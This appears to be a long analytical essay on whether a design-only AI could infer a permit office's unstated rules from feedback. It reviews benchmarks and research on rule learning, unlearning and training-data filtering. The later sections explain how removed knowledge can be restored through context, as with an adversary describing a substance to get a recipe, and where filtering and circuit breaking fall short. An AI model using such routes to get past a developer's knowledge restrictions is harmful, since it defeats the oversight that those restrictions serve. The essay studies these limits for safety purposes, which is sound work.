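Li and colleagues tested a case close to the 64-candidate one in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The hidden code had three positions and 20 possible colours, which made 60 candidate rules, and each response gave feedback on every position. Without names, TRACE tested 51 candidates on average and found the code in 74% of 100 runs. With names, it tested 18 on average and found the code in 99%.

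With three colours, and so nine candidates, TRACE tested about nine candidates without names and four with them. In theory, the number tested with names shouldn't depend on the length of the list if the extraction probability stays the same, but it rose from four to 18 as the list grew. This is probably because a random guess contains the right colour less often when there are more colours, so the responses name it less often.

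In the movie experiment, simulated users wanted a film or television show of a certain type, period, genre or age rating. There were 36 possible requirements, and each proposal contained three titles. At its default settings, TRACE satisfied the user in 51% of runs without named reasons and 90% with them. When Li and colleagues gave every method the same maximum number of proposals, TRACE with named reasons succeeded in 73% of runs within 20 proposals and 86% within 60. The best of the methods that only prompted a language model with the same named reasons reached 42% and 48%.

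That comparison is weak evidence about the best current models, because the prompted methods used Qwen3-4B, a small language model. TRACE called no language model and interpreted the responses with hand-written rules. A game of twenty questions shows the effect of naming the violated requirement more clearly. The same small model succeeded in 19% to 43% of runs when the feedback included only whether a response contradicted the model's assumptions, and in every run when the feedback also named the requirement that was violated.

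In one sample run, the user wanted sports television shows from the 1980s, and the first response mentioned all three requirements. TRACE then used 45 more proposals to confirm them, fifteen for each. A contractor can't request 45 more permits to check what the office already told her. When the researchers cut the test to one proposal per candidate, TRACE needed an average of 4.4 proposals, and its success rate within the limit of 20 was 65%. With five proposals per candidate, supplying up to two true requirements at the start reduced the average from 18.6 proposals to 10.1.

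The researchers also replaced some of the named reasons with a wrong value of the same kind, such as the wrong decade. TRACE still succeeded in 74% of runs when a fifth of the reasons were false, and in 60% when half were false. The best method that adopted each reason without testing it succeeded in 23% of runs when no reasons were replaced, 16% when a fifth were false, and 8% when half were false.

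This is good evidence for testing a stated reason before relying on it, but Li and colleagues corrupted only the names and left the check for contradictions accurate. TRACE depends heavily on that check. When the small language model did the check in the version without names, the share of runs in which any proposal satisfied the user fell from 57% to 21%. An official who gives a false reason could mislead the system about both the name and the contradiction.

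Missing responses did less damage than false reasons. With names and accurate responses, at least one proposal satisfied the user in 95% of runs. Blanking out 70% of the responses lowered that share to 87%, while making half of the named reasons false lowered it to 67%. A contractor who doesn't know why the office turned her down may therefore help the system more by saying so than by guessing.

Knowing the rules didn't always produce a plan that followed them. In a travel-planning test, TRACE adopted all the user's requirements in 84% of cases when Qwen3-4B wrote the plans and in 86% when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote them. But only 16% of Qwen3-4B's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek's. A design-only AI could likewise learn all the permit office's rules and still design a station that breaks one.

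### Where institutions depart from the model

The guarantees for TRACE assume that the rules stay fixed, that the list contains all of them, and that no response contradicts a true rule. The guarantee for named reasons also assumes that every wrong candidate conflicts with what the user wants. That is reasonable for films, since a user who wants a film from the 1990s will object to one from the 1980s.

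Building rules are often different, because a station can usually exceed a requirement without anyone objecting. Suppose the system adopts the false rule that generators must stand at least 50 metres from a house. Its designs will obey this rule, the office will approve them, and no official will tell it that the generator could have been closer. The town will pay for longer cables on every project, and the reports will never reveal the mistake. The falsification guarantee allows TRACE to collect harmless extra rules like this one, but the guarantee for named reasons no longer applies.

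A related form of excess caution appears in inverse constraint learning, where an algorithm tries to infer a hidden constraint by watching an expert who respects it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the algorithm recovers a larger set, which also includes the states that lead to a violation. For a car that must not hit a wall, the set would include the wall and any state in which the car is moving too fast to stop in time. A system that studied only approved pumping stations could similarly mistake an experienced engineer's safety margin for the office's limit.

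A different kind of error occurs when a system doesn't consider the real reason for a refusal. A system trained on hydraulics can list noise, height and distance as possible grounds, because they are properties of the drawing. It is less likely to list the number of firms able to bid for the control equipment. If the town rejected the specification because too few firms could bid, but didn't explain this, the system would look for a fault in the equipment.

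Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this problem with a robot arm. In one example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table. Ordinary methods choose whichever of the robot's existing explanations best fits the push, without checking whether any of them fits well. Bobu and colleagues had the robot also estimate how well each explanation fit, so that low confidence in all of them served as a warning.

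They acknowledge that a robot with a rich set of explanations can usually find one that fits a single correction fairly well and treat whatever doesn't fit as noise. It takes many more corrections to show that no explanation in the set fits them all. This weakness matters here because a capable design system could probably explain two or three refusals in dozens of ways.

Officials use discretion, for the reasons Lipsky gave, so we can't assume that their responses never contradict a true rule. Suppose they wrongly object to 5% of designs that obey a particular true rule, in terms that contradict it. The rule would then survive fifteen such designs in a row only 46% of the time. If it failed, TRACE would set the rule aside at least until it had adopted something else. Nowak describes gentler ways to handle unreliable answers, though they require extra designs. One is to repeat a question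 and take the majority answer, and another is to lower a candidate rule's weight instead of eliminating it.

Exceptions can make a rule harder to learn even when officials give reasons. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) concerns a model in which a teacher corrects a learner's mistake by pointing to a distinguishing feature. The limit on an earlier algorithm's mistakes did not depend on the number of possible features, but in the worst case it grew with the square of the number of exceptions, so twice as many exceptions could mean four times as many mistakes. The paper improves on this limit for a slightly more restricted kind of feedback.

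Planning appeals give a rough idea of how often a second official disagrees with the first. Sherratt (2026), in *Is your appeal decision written in the stars?*, reports that inspectors in England allowed 31% of the 10,097 planning appeals they decided in 2025/26. This isn't an error rate for refusals, because applicants choose which decisions to appeal and some appeals concern applications the authority failed to decide in time. Inspectors at the most formal inquiries, where they allowed 72% of appeals, also usually had far more information than the authority. But Sherratt also says that inspectors and authorities usually apply the same policies, and inspectors allowed 30% of even the simpler appeals decided on written evidence. A system that treats each refusal as proof of a rule would learn some rules that an inspector would not have enforced.

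Changes to the rules make old reports misleading. If the town lowers its limit from 45 to 40 decibels, the earlier approval at 42 becomes evidence for a rule that no longer exists. A system that has permanently ruled out every limit below 42 can never find the new one. It could give old reports less weight, but then it would need more new ones to reach the same confidence. Even close observers of a regulator may disagree about whether its standard has changed, as with the FDA's ivonescimab letter.

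A design can also be refused for two reasons at once. Suppose the office objects to both the generator's noise and the height of the fuel tank, but gives no reasons when it refuses. The system makes the generator quieter and receives another refusal. If it assumes that only one rule applies, it will wrongly conclude that there is no rule about noise. It might then lower the tank, restore the cheaper, louder generator and receive a third refusal. Only a design that fixes both faults will pass, and the system has no particular reason to try the two changes together.

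In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) denied the company Oklo's application to build and operate a small reactor in Idaho. Weiss (2022), in *Citing 'Significant Information Gaps,' NRC Cans Oklo Advanced Reactor Project*, reports that the regulator found gaps in the description of potential accidents and in the classification of safety systems and components, so fixing only one of them might not have been enough to win approval.

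The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) gives the applicant's failure to supply information as the formal ground. The refusal therefore revealed much more about what an application must contain than about which reactors the regulator would accept. A system told only that "the NRC denied the reactor" might redesign the reactor when it should have written a fuller account of possible accidents.

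### How many designs can a project afford?

At eight weeks per decision, six smaller applications in a row could take 48 weeks in England, plus the time to redraw the station between them. The authority may also be able to end the search early. Under section 70A of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990* (1990), an authority in England may decline to consider an application if it has refused more than one similar application in the past two years and no appeal against those refusals is pending or has been decided. It must also think the relevant considerations, including the development plan, haven't changed significantly. Applications count as similar if the authority thinks the land and the development are the same or substantially the same.

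In the search through 64 noise limits, the office denied the designs at 62 and 46 decibels before it approved one at 38. If the office had regarded a quieter generator as substantially the same development, it could have declined to consider the third design. The system would then have been unable to narrow the limit beyond 16 possibilities, and the town would not have got its pumping station.

Estates Gazette explains that the power to decline similar applications is meant to discourage developers from wearing down an authority by applying repeatedly. A judgment published by the National Archives quotes letters from January 2024 in which Bridgend council, in Wales, declined to consider two applications for nine homes each because it thought they were similar to a proposal it had recently refused, which had also failed on appeal.

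An appeal is a poor substitute for submitting another design. According to Sherratt, inspectors will now decide most written appeals on the evidence submitted with the original application, so a different official reassesses the same design. Larger disputes can take much longer, with a median of 30 weeks for planning appeals decided by inquiry in the year to June (Planning Inspectorate, 2026).

With so few attempts available, repeating a rejected idea wastes one, and language models don't reliably avoid doing so. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) found that models can propose rejected options again even when the rejections are visible to them, though they do so less when the input explicitly says an option was rejected.

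Each attempt takes far longer in the nuclear industry. The NRC (2022) denied Oklo's application almost 22 months after receiving it, following several requests for information, audits and public meetings, and left the company free to apply again. Six rounds at that pace would take about eleven years. Oklo probably learned more from the requests for information than from the denial, since each request gave it something specific to answer while the application was still open.

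A firm that builds many pumping stations could collect reports much faster than one town can. Forty projects would produce at least forty decisions, more than enough to find one limit among 64 even with the unreliable answers described earlier. But the projects would go to different offices, and each office might have its own limit. Pooling the reports would help the system learn the rules that the offices share, such as treating noise at a house as a ground for refusal, but it might have to start again to find the exact limit in the next town.

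## Do language models learn unstated rules from feedback?

When a contractor reports that a generator is too loud, a system can fix the fault by moving the generator. It can also infer the unstated rule, which is a limit on noise at the nearest house. It can then apply that rule by designing a quiet station for the next site before anyone objects.

A system may manage one of these and fail at the others. It can move the generator and learn nothing about the office, or learn every rule and still break one, as the small model did in most of its travel plans in the TRACE experiments. In tests from 2026, the strongest language models almost always fixed fully described faults but were less reliable at inferring unstated rules. In the most direct test, a strong model passed about 60% of the cases that required the hidden rule, and a weaker one passed 8%.

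### Fixing the reported fault

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models short writing tasks with requirements that a program could check, such as an exact word count, certain words in certain positions, or a set number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a very small Qwen model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

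Better feedback could not have prevented the weaker models' failures, because the feedback was already complete. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged whether the program's feedback was to cut ten words or add twenty. In many failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft word for word, and runs with such repeats were much less likely to recover. Better first drafts don't explain the differences between models either, since Llama 3.1 8B met the length requirements 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other small models when all four started from identical drafts.

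In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at tasks in coding, medicine, research and instruction-following, with feedback after each failure. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 842 of the revisions and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. In one task, a model advising on side jobs was instructed to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that the model should have declined, but GPT-5.2 answered the question in all five attempts and changed only the painting business it recommended.

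Even a revision that addressed all the feedback could fail by breaking a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened most in tasks with many separate criteria, which building projects also have. For example, a thicker enclosure might satisfy the noise officer but leave the generator without enough air.

Yen and colleagues also measured how much a reason helps. On specialist reasoning tasks from CL-bench, they counted how many requirements the first attempt failed but the best later attempt met.

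| What the model received | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so each attempt started afresh | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model that had not seen the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

On these tasks, learning only that an answer had been refused did not help, and neither did a critic's guess about what the grader wanted. Coding was different for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 17 to 26 percentage points more often when it learned only that its code had failed than when it made five independent attempts, because it could work out what was wrong with the code. A design-only AI might likewise learn from a bare report that a pump had failed, because it can recalculate the hydraulics, but it can't calculate why a permit office refused an application.

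*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, tested engineering design with 101 tasks from nine fields, including control systems, structures and robotics, and checked each design by simulation or a similar program. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of the tasks, and no model passed any in analogue chip design. Those models are long out of date, but even a score of 100% from a newer model wouldn't show that it can learn unstated rules, because the task descriptions contain the requirements and a program decides whether the design works.

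Each of these tests ends when the model passes the checker or runs out of attempts. Nobody then gives the model a second task under the same rules to see whether it learned anything from the first.

### Corrections that point to a category

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, built a benchmark called CLR-Bench to test whether models learn a rule from corrections or only remember the corrections. In one task, based on an audit of travel expenses, the model has to write a program that counts the flight segments each department has claimed. The model is told that segments in "review queue B8" don't count and that Lufthansa is in that queue. It is also told that the label stands for a real-world category, but the name "B8" gives no clue to which one.

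The model submits a practice program, which usually fails. The feedback then shows that Thai Airways belongs to queue B8, like Lufthansa, and that ITA Airways does not. Thai Airways' membership in the queue rules out some obvious guesses, such as European airlines. The hidden category is the founding members of Star Alliance, a group of airlines that cooperate on routes and tickets.

A model can pass the practice task by adding Thai Airways to a list of exceptions. The test that follows includes founding members that no feedback has mentioned, such as United Airlines, along with seven airlines outside the category. A model that relies on its list of exceptions will count United's flights and get the total wrong.

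The airline rule is the first level of a chain. Each of the next three levels adds another hidden rule, and the old rules stay in force. There are 80 hidden rules across 20 chains in ten fields, from pharmacy reviews to port inspections. Each level is tested on five sets of records, called cells, for a total of 400. Half of the cells contain only examples that the instructions revealed, so a program that learned nothing from feedback could still score 50%. The other 200 require the hidden rules.

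Qiu and colleagues compared six published in-context learning methods in which a model writes notes on its attempts and reads them before later ones. ACE, for instance, keeps an itemised list of advice, while Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single crib sheet after every attempt and GEPA rewrites the model's standing instructions. The researchers also tried using none of these methods and putting the raw record of past attempts and feedback into the input.

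The table gives the share of the 200 rule-dependent cells that each version solved with two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Luna and the stronger GPT-6-Sol. The "lesson" is an extra text, described below.

| Method | Luna, feedback only | Luna, with lesson | Sol, feedback only | Sol, with lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 8% | 46% | 59% | 68% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 8% | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| GEPA | 3% | 39% | 37% | 48% |
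| EvoSkill | 1% | 7% | 35% | 52% |
| ReasoningBank | 3% | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| Training-Free GRPO | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Raw record | 13% | 44% | 49% | 71% |

With Luna, none of the six methods raised overall accuracy more than 5 points above that of a model without feedback, and two lowered it, because Luna's notes rarely identified the category behind a label. After the airline practice, for example, ACE's notes recorded Lufthansa and Thai Airways as members and ITA Airways as a non-member, and advised going by the airline's exact name. Across ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, 91% of Luna's notes on a new label contained only the values from practice or nothing useful about the label, and only 6% named the category or listed its members. ACE still passed 95% of the practice levels this way, so the practice results alone would have suggested that it was learning very well.

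Luna may just have been cautious, since two members and one non-member are weak evidence for a general rule. Qiu and colleagues checked this by revealing another member from the second practice attempt onwards, so that a list of exceptions failed twice. ACE, GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet mostly added the new member to the list. They recognised the one member that practice never revealed in only 4% to 14% of cases, about as rarely as before. Luna rose from 19.5% to 42% when its input included the raw record, which showed that lists kept failing, a fact the notes left out.

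Sol did much better with the same feedback. Using ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet, it solved almost 120 of the 200 cells, and 58% of its notes named the category or listed its members. Without feedback it solved 1% of these cells, so it had not simply guessed the categories from the instructions. This is the best evidence here that a current model can infer an unstated rule from a few corrections. Each chain was run only once, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between 8% and 60% is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

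A strong model alone wasn't enough. Training-Free GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. None of its practice groups was mixed, so its notebook stayed empty with both models. ReasoningBank saved general advice, such as to infer the full category behind an example. Sol then excluded values because of a vague resemblance, and wrongly excluded 79% of those outside the category. A design system with the same fault might stop specifying motors after a report that one generator was too loud.

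### What the lesson changed

The lesson was a short text that Qiu and colleagues added whenever a model updated its notes. It was identical for every task and named no category. One part stated the convention that each label stands for a well-known named group, such as an alliance or an official list, rather than a property such as region or size. The rest instructed the model to decide on the category, write down its name and apply it to every value, including values that never came up in feedback.

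The convention, which told Luna what sort of category to look for, accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Alone, it raised ACE's overall accuracy with Luna from 52.5% to 71.5%, while the procedure alone, which told Luna only to look for a category, raised it to 55%. Stating the convention once, at the first level, still raised accuracy to 63.8%. Where that effect faded, the notes went back to describing properties. For example, one described airports in OPEC countries as "airports in Africa".

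So Luna had the knowledge and the evidence but lacked the right kind of hypothesis. It was like the robot arm with no concept of distance from the table, except that Luna had the concept and needed a prompt to use it. A contractor could accidentally supply a similar prompt. "They work from a table of limits" doesn't state any limit, but a system could use it to interpret every later refusal.

CLR-Bench's results are hard to apply to a permit office. The noise limit at the pumping station is a property with a threshold, and a model following the lesson would not look for such properties. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises a familiar group, which is a different problem from searching through 64 possible limits. Its feedback is also unusually helpful because it states whether each changed value belongs to the label, as if the office had marked each item on the drawing as acceptable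 or not.

### A promotion game with new bosses

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids familiar categories by inventing the rules. It has models repeatedly play 20 text games, some deliberately contrary to common sense. The game most like an institution is SynergyCorp, where the player tries to win promotions from a series of bosses, and stealing a colleague's lunch can help but working hard does not.

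Each type of boss prefers some kinds of action to others, and the things on a boss's desk give clues to the type, although some are decoys. Repeating an action wins less approval each time. Breaking one taboo erases the approval a player has built up, and some bosses change their preferences halfway to a promotion. The player has 30 actions. Each game has new bosses but the same underlying rules, so a player who remembers only what one boss liked will soon stop making progress.

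Over five games, Kimi K3 reached an average peak of 91.7% of the best possible score and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 90.3%, compared with 91.2% for the best human player. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 27.3% and GPT-5 Mini 16.1%. Opus 5 had an average peak of 86.1%, and its best game was the last one in all three of its runs, which is what one would expect if it was learning.

Records of a later game, in which three models faced the same new bosses, show what the better players had learned. Opus 5 had stopped using actions to find out what it could tell from the desks. In many cases it used what it knew about desks to choose an effective action straight away, and it got the maximum score of 137. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's tastes from scratch and scored 67. This is a single game, but it clearly shows a model applying a rule to a new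 case.

High scores did not require full knowledge of the rules. Li and colleagues searched the logs for evidence that models had worked out eight aspects of the game. Kimi K3 had the highest peak score, but its logs contained complete evidence for only three. Only Opus 5's logs showed that it fully understood the taboo, and no model's logs showed that it had found the full bonus for stealing lunch and then talking in buzzwords. Some logs were too terse to show whether a model had worked out a rule, and the researchers did not label Opus 5.5. Still, a system could probably become good at getting permits long before it could describe how the office works, so asking it about the office may not reveal what it has learned.

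Opus 5's score depended heavily on the software around it. It reached its 86.1% inside OpenCode, a program that let it review old feedback and run calculations during a game. In a simpler setup that supplied the full record of earlier games but had no such tools, it peaked at 27.7%. A low score in one setup is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn a rule.

Across the ten games whose details changed between rounds, some models learned more slowly than when the same round repeated. Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 points per round to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, one GPT-5 Mini run repeatedly served whatever was first on the menu, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. A design system could make the same mistake by copying the layout of an approved station to a site where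 the house is on the other side.

Models also inferred rules that were too broad. In a game about fusing gems, one run of Opus 5 tried a single advanced combination and failed. Its note-keeping method then wrote an instruction never to attempt any other advanced combination, including one that would have worked, and the score stayed at 83 for the rest of the scored games. Keeping raw records offers some protection against this, because the model can re-examine the original failure. With Kimi K3, keeping full records worked better overall than any method that condensed them, but results with Opus 5 were mixed. Yen and colleagues also found that replacing earlier attempts with a summary cut success by 14.4 percentage points on medical tasks and made little difference on coding tasks.

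### When the model has the rules

In another game, a player assigns guests to the rooms of a haunted inn. In one run, Opus 5 correctly stated the relevant taboos and then filled the rooms so carelessly that the last guest had nowhere safe to sleep. A final score alone can't show whether a model failed to find the rules or failed to plan around them.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESS*, separated the two by telling models the rules in some runs. In their puzzles, a player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When the game rejects a path, it highlights the squares that broke a rule. The researchers ran eight games five times each, with and without a plain statement of the rules. The score compares how many actions models and people needed, and 100 means the model solved every level about as efficiently as people did.

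Opus 5 scored 59.9 without the rules and 97.8 with them, and it cleared every level in all 40 runs. General advice of the same length raised its score to only 63.6, so the rules themselves made the difference. Nearly all of the difficulty for this model was in discovering them. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 8.0 without the rules, 9.1 with the general advice and 10.1 with the rules, so it could make little use of them.

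These results imply that the same report can help some systems much more than others. If a contractor passed on the whole planning code, a system like Opus 5 would become an excellent applicant, while the smaller system would barely improve.

Claude Fable 5, the best of 18 models, solved 24% of the levels in 17 unpublished games without being given the rules. Software that let models write and run code raised Opus 5's score on those games from 30.6 to 68.1. Part of that increase came from levels where the code submitted three or more candidate paths in one turn and used the game to find the right one, which no applicant can do. Without those levels, the score was 55.3.

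### Choosing what to test

A system that can't try everything has to choose informative attempts. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with invented decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. The model picks one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest, and a hidden rule determines the best action based on a few of the facts in each case. Between batches of cases, the model may invent test cases and see how well each action would have worked. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One fact stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third begins to count in the opposite direction.

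On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6-Sol 61.9 and GPT-6-Luna 35.1. When Wang and colleagues let the models see the completed cases, which were normally hidden, scores rose by 9.4 points on average. When they instead forced the models to run more tests, the average number of distinct tests rose from 34 to 54 and scores fell by 2 points. They suspect that the models chose uninformative tests, which fits both results, but they did not measure test quality directly.

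The results on visible cases are more relevant to a design-only AI, which will get most of its evidence from projects that people wanted to build anyway. GPT-6-Sol ran about 99 distinct tests per episode, and 99 planning applications, made one after another at eight weeks each, would take 15 years. The benchmark suggests that models use evidence they are given better than evidence they have to find, so the shortage of experiments may protect a town less than it appears to.

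The unannounced change hurt performance more. The six models that had been scoring clearly above chance fell by 27 points on average in the first batch after the change, and none fully recovered. In 36% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could compare, the model described the rule the same way before and after. Models were better at noticing that a new fact mattered than that an old fact's effect had reversed. If a town that used to favour diesel generators for their reliability began to refuse them for their fumes, a similar system might keep specifying them for some time.

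### What these models already knew

None of these experiments tested a model whose training had left out the subject of the hidden rules. CLR-Bench excludes such models by design, because Qiu and colleagues kept a category only if Luna could name it when given feedback and the lesson, and could correctly sort at least 80% of the values. Sol's 60% therefore measures how often it connected a few corrections to something it had already learned about the world.

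A permit office offers many chances to make such connections. Suppose the office refuses metal cladding on Mill Lane and Church Street but accepts it on Station Road. A general-purpose model has learned that towns protect their historic districts, so it may infer that the first two streets are in one, and use brick on the next old street without being asked. A system that has learned only hydraulics, electrical engineering and materials has only the street names to distinguish the cases. It could still keep a list of exceptions, as Luna did, but the list would help only on streets where the office had already ruled.

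SynergyCorp and the grid puzzles come closer to the case of an ignorant system, because no model could have seen their rules in advance. Success there shows that a model can find a rule it hasn't seen before. But the models that played SynergyCorp had been trained on plenty of text about bosses, favours and taboos, and the game listed the actions they could take. An ignorant system would have to discover that the town has a permit office and that somebody there has preferences.

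A design-only AI might get better at learning unstated rules without reading about institutions. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 puzzle games, then tested it on games with rules it had not met in that training. The number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. Its scores on four unrelated tests of discovery also rose by an average of 4.1 points, with the clearest gains in breaking ciphers and choosing experiments. These gains are small and start from a low base, and the model had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Still, they suggest that developers who removed every mention of permit offices from the training data could still teach a system to find hidden rules by training it on technical puzzles.

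## Can feedback replace knowledge that was left out of training?

Puzzle training might make a system good at finding hidden rules, but the puzzles contain nothing about permit offices. The system would most likely learn about those from the contractor. She would teach it about town government without meaning to, because the quickest way to get her permit is to explain who refused the last design and why.

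### Tigers, zebras and permit offices

The main argument that such explanations can fill the gap comes from research on unlearning, which means trying to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued that a model can still use an idea even after it has been perfectly removed.

They assume that a model builds complex concepts out of simpler ones. In their example, the model knows six simple features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

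Suppose the developer doesn't want the model to reason about tigers and removes that concept completely, but leaves the simpler concepts "big" and "striped". The model needs these to recognise zebras, so removing them would damage uses that the developer wants to keep.

The last premise is that the model can learn in context. If a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model regains the definition and can reason about tigers roughly as it did before.

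Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning", and the term also covers knowledge that the model never had. They point out that no removal method can do better than a model trained without any text about tigers, and even that model can use the user's definition. They conclude that a developer who wants to keep a model away from a subject also has to control its input.

They argued this but ran no experiment to test it. They also had an adversary in mind, such as someone who gets a bomb recipe by describing the substance's properties without naming it. A contractor wants to help the system, which probably makes the problem harder for the developer. An adversary has to work out what knowledge is missing and how to put it back, while a contractor supplies it without knowing it was missing and corrects the system when it misunderstands her.

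The argument depends most on the system already having the simpler concepts. A system trained on hydraulics, electrical engineering and materials probably has many of those needed to understand a permit office. Engineering texts are full of limits, tolerances and acceptance tests, and a valve that fails its pressure test goes back to the factory. The system could therefore understand the permit office as a kind of test bench for drawings. That would be enough to make sense of "too loud", but it would miss that the office listens to neighbours and that people can appeal its decisions.

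### Models that lack the facts but can read

Several groups have trained models on filtered data, and two of them checked whether the models could use the missing facts when the input supplied them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a training dataset, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Their stricter filter used a list of suspicious terms and discarded about 8% of the documents. The filtered models scored at about chance on questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. The researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

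They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked it for questions that experts could answer from memory, and that other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract.

For a design-only AI, this experiment is good evidence about reports that state a rule outright. If the contractor writes that the night-time noise limit is 45 decibels, a system with no training in planning law can probably use the figure. The experiment is weaker evidence about unstated rules, because the abstract always contained the answer.

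O'Brien and colleagues did find a way to stop the models from using the abstracts. Circuit breaking is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and the retrained models tended not to answer correctly even when given the answer. It would be a poor choice for the pumping station, because a system that can't process a permit refusal can't use it to fix the design. Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with further training on biology texts.

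In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a different method to make their models ignorant of a subject. They steered what the models learned about it into a small, dedicated set of parameters and then set those parameters to zero. They expect these models to be just as able to use information in the input, though they didn't test this.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) report the clearest numbers in *Knowledgeless Language Models*. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184, so that the models could not attach facts to names. Each model had an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of factual questions, LAMA and SQuAD, with and without a text containing the relevant information.

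| Model and questions | From memory, ordinary | From memory, names removed | With text, ordinary | With text, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B, LAMA | 40.3 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| LLaMA-3B, SQuAD | 39.7 | 1.9 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| SmolLM-1.7B, LAMA | 33.8 | 3.7 | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SmolLM-1.7B, SQuAD | 27.5 | 1.9 | 49.8 | 56.7 |

Removing names from the training data nearly eliminated the models' ability to recall facts but slightly improved their reading comprehension. The models also looked things up more often. In one test with a Wikipedia search tool, the model trained without names searched for 56% of the questions, compared with 41% for its counterpart trained with names. It gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the counterpart.

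If the result carries over, a design system trained without information about permit offices would rely more on the contractor's reports than one trained with it, and might ask her for more of them. Leaving that information out of training may therefore not keep the system from learning about institutions.

The models were small, and Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned them on each set of questions. They also put placeholders in the questions and supporting texts, so the models never encountered an unfamiliar name. More importantly, the training text still contained plenty of sentences about what presidents, courts and councils do, with only the names missing. These models lacked facts about particular institutions, but a design-only AI trained without any text about institutions would also lack the concept of an institution.

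### When the concept is missing too

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, came closer to that case with models trained only on English text from before 1931. They tested these models on programming in Python, which appeared sixty years later. The input included a few example Python functions, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

The models did far worse than otherwise identical models trained on the modern web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow.

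A design-only AI in the same position could probably copy an approved drawing and change the enclosure long before it could prepare an application for an unfamiliar kind of building. But Python is a hard test, because one wrong character can ruin a program, whereas a single sentence can explain that an office can refuse a drawing. The models were also weak by current standards. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and much of its training text came from poor scans of old books and newspapers. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A stronger system without knowledge of institutions might learn about them from far fewer reports.

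The project also showed how hard it is to leave a subject out of training. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but an earlier version of the model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger version learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

Documents about institutions would be harder to find than documents from after 1930, because a good textbook on pumps mentions building codes, tenders and inspections in passing. A filter that catches most of the relevant documents can also remove many harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien's classifier for hazardous biology was set to catch 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes data filtering as promising, but lists expense, filtering errors and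 damage to data quality among the difficulties.

Even a thorough filter may let through something that matters. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced some unsafe images even though all their training pictures had passed a safety classifier. When the researchers rebuilt the collection from 1.5 million real web images, filtered in the same way, 23.1% of the output was unsafe.

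O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering worked better for them because it can suppress precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model learns from a small number of documents. It seems less effective against general tendencies, such as toxic language, which don't depend on any precise fact. If they're right, a developer could fairly reliably keep a town's 45-decibel limit out of a model, but would find it much harder to keep out the general idea that people object to things.

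### Facts that nobody can guess

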